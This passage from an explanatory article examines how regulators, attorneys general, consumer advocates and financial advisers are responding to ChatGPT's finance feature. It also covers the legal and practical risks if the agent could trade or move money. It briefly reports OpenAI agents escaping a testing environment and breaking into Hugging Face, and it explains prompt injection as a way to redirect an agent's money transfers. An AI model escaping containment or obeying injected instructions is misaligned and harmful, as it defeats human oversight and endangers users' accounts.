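DFS also wants to know who pays when an AI assistant recommends a credit card or bank account, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026). The CFPB addressed the same issue in the steering circular it withdrew in 2025. OpenAI has not said whether it would take a fee for sending a user to a card issuer. A clear answer to DFS would help show whether ChatGPT's card recommendations carry a hidden conflict of interest.

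OpenAI may not have to answer, because a request for information is not a subpoena. DFS's authority is clearest over the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses, but it could still influence OpenAI indirectly, for example by telling New York banks what to check before they give an AI agent access to customers' accounts. Asrow said the responses were "essential to developing clear expectations", which suggests guidance is more likely than an immediate enforcement case.

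Other New York officials have warned consumers directly. Fingerlakes1.com's *New York warns against sharing private information with AI chatbots* (2026) reported in November that the state's consumer protection officials advised people to keep personal records out of their prompts and check each service's privacy settings. The advice was about chatbots in general, but someone who follows it would hesitate to link a bank account to one.

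### The attorneys general

State attorneys general began investigating OpenAI as a company four weeks after the finance feature launched. New York's attorney general issued a subpoena on 12 June, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026). The subpoena covers subjects including advertising, user engagement, consumer and health data, and activities involving children and older people. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with the states.

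Linked bank accounts are not on the reported list by name, but "consumer data" is broad enough to cover them. The feature has since reached the plans that carry ads, so investigators would have good reason to ask whether a user's balances can affect which ads appear.

On 23 September, 26 attorneys general warned Congress in a letter that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system". *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) explains that the letter centers on OpenAI agents that escaped a testing environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attorneys general were concerned about an agent attacking important computer systems, so the letter is less relevant to financial advice than its wording suggests.

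One of their demands could still affect the finance feature. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) stresses that a federal law should not override state AI regulation, and should let attorneys general enforce the federal rules too. With the CFPB less active, states are the most likely enforcers of the ban on abusive practices. A federal law that overrode only AI-specific state rules might leave New York's general consumer protection law intact, but one that barred states from regulating AI products in any way could prevent New York from using that law against ChatGPT.

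### Consumer advocates and human advisers

Consumer advocates have mostly responded to parts of the issue. The Center for Democracy and Technology raised privacy concerns, while Consumer Reports wanted both privacy protection and free access to bank data. These positions are compatible with products like the finance feature, since an advocate can support letting people send their bank data to ChatGPT and still want strict limits on what OpenAI does with it.

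Advocates have attacked other chatbots more directly for giving professional advice. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America led a complaint to the FTC and state officials about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as licensed therapists. A similar complaint against OpenAI would be harder to make because OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not a registered adviser, so the complaint would have to rest on what the answers do or who pays for them.

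Human advisers mainly object that OpenAI is not held accountable as they are. A registered adviser pays for a compliance program, faces SEC or state examinations and can lose the right to work in the industry. OpenAI can offer similar portfolio advice without these burdens and risks while its legal status remains unresolved. Andrew Herzog, a planner, raised the same issue when he asked whether anyone would sue OpenAI over bad advice.

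Advisers also have a commercial interest in this argument. One who charges 1% a year on a $500,000 portfolio earns $5,000, while a year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240. Requiring OpenAI to register would raise a competitor's costs and might push it out of the market. This interest does not make the advisers' objection wrong, but the objection is a stronger argument for giving OpenAI the same duties when it does the same work than for stopping ChatGPT from discussing investments.

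### The case for wider access

The main argument for leaving the finance feature alone is that most of its users would not otherwise use a fiduciary adviser. An adviser who charges 1% of a client's portfolio a year would earn $50 from someone with $5,000, which would not pay for an hour's work. ChatGPT can answer that person's questions at almost no extra cost, and the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues suggests that its general advice on saving would help.

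Strict rules could take this help away from the people with the fewest alternatives. OpenAI could afford to register, but if free users brought in too little revenue to justify the legal risk, it might leave investment advice out of the free plan, as PortfolioPilot does. A rule that led ChatGPT to answer every question about funds with "consult a professional" would prevent much more good advice than bad. Even the House Democrats acknowledged that AI could help investors compare strategies and make better-informed decisions.

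A related view is that existing law is enough. Daly's comparison with earlier computer models suggests this, as does Asrow's testimony to New York legislators, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in the Underwriting and Pricing of Insurance* (2025), which describes existing law as adapting to AI. The bans on fraud, deception and abusive practices apply whatever technology a company uses. In 1987, SEC staff applied the 1940 Act to financial planners without a new statute. Rules written for today's chatbots could be out of date within a year or two.

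This view is persuasive about what the laws say but less so about whether anyone will apply them. A broad ban on abusive practices does little for users if the main federal agency has stopped looking for new cases, and OpenAI has little reason to limit its service because of a 1987 staff paper. A short SEC statement on when personalized answers require registration would remove much of the uncertainty without a new law. It could also protect general education about saving and investing, which nobody seems to want to restrict.

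### What changes if ChatGPT can act

So far, OpenAI plans to let users act on ChatGPT's answers through steps such as applying for a credit card, but not by trading shares or moving money from linked accounts. If ChatGPT could also trade or move money, an error could take effect before the user noticed it.

Suppose ChatGPT advises the earlier subscriber, whose brokerage account holds mostly their employer's shares, to sell $40,000 of them. Today the subscriber would have to log in to the broker and place the order, and might stop to ask about tax. An agent could sell immediately. If the shares had cost $15,000, the taxable gain would be $25,000, and federal tax at 15% would be $3,750. The subscriber would still owe that tax even if they bought the shares back the next day.

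The subscriber might say they wanted a plan and had not yet told ChatGPT to sell. The broker would point to its warning that it does not supervise outside agents, and OpenAI would point to the limits on liability in its terms. The House Democrats described this gap in responsibility.

Several of OpenAI's legal defences would also become weaker:

- **Investment advice:** Unlike the publisher in *Lowe*, an agent that trades at its own discretion would have authority over its users' money. OpenAI might also start to count as managing those investments, and 1,250 accounts of $80,000 would bring it to $100 million.
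- **Brokerage:** A company in the business of carrying out securities trades for others generally has to register as a broker. Whether sending orders to a registered broker is enough would depend on OpenAI's role and how it was paid.
- **Free speech:** Placing a trade is conduct, so *Chiles* would give OpenAI much less protection than it might for an answer in a chat.
- **Workplace retirement plans:** ERISA treats anyone with discretionary control over a plan's assets as a fiduciary. The five-part test that now makes fiduciary status unlikely applies only to advice.

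Bank transfers raise a different problem, because Regulation E's protection against unauthorized transfers might not apply. If a customer gives someone else the means to use an account, that person's transfers usually count as authorized until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. How this rule applies to software is unsettled. If a court treated an AI agent like a person given access to the account, the customer might be liable for a $5,000 transfer that the agent should have made for $500.

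Agents also create new opportunities for criminals. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the AI reads. The instructions might cause a read-only feature to give bad advice or expose data. If an agent can move money from a bank account, it might send the money to the attacker.

Many small decisions could also add up to a market risk. Suppose a million users let ChatGPT manage $80,000 each, and a model update lowers its target share of stocks by five percentage points. ChatGPT would then try to sell $4 billion of stocks, perhaps on the same day. If ChatGPT only gave advice, people would read it at different times and many would ignore it.

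OpenAI could reduce these risks with some of the safeguards the House Democrats listed, such as limits on order size, approval before each trade and a log of every action. A $1,000 limit would have blocked the $40,000 sale, and a log would have recorded the subscriber's request. ChatGPT Work already asks for confirmation before making a payment. But people may approve requests out of habit, and each approval gives the bank and OpenAI evidence that the customer agreed. The most useful confirmation would therefore explain both the action and its consequence, in this case that selling the shares would probably add $3,750 to the subscriber's tax bill.
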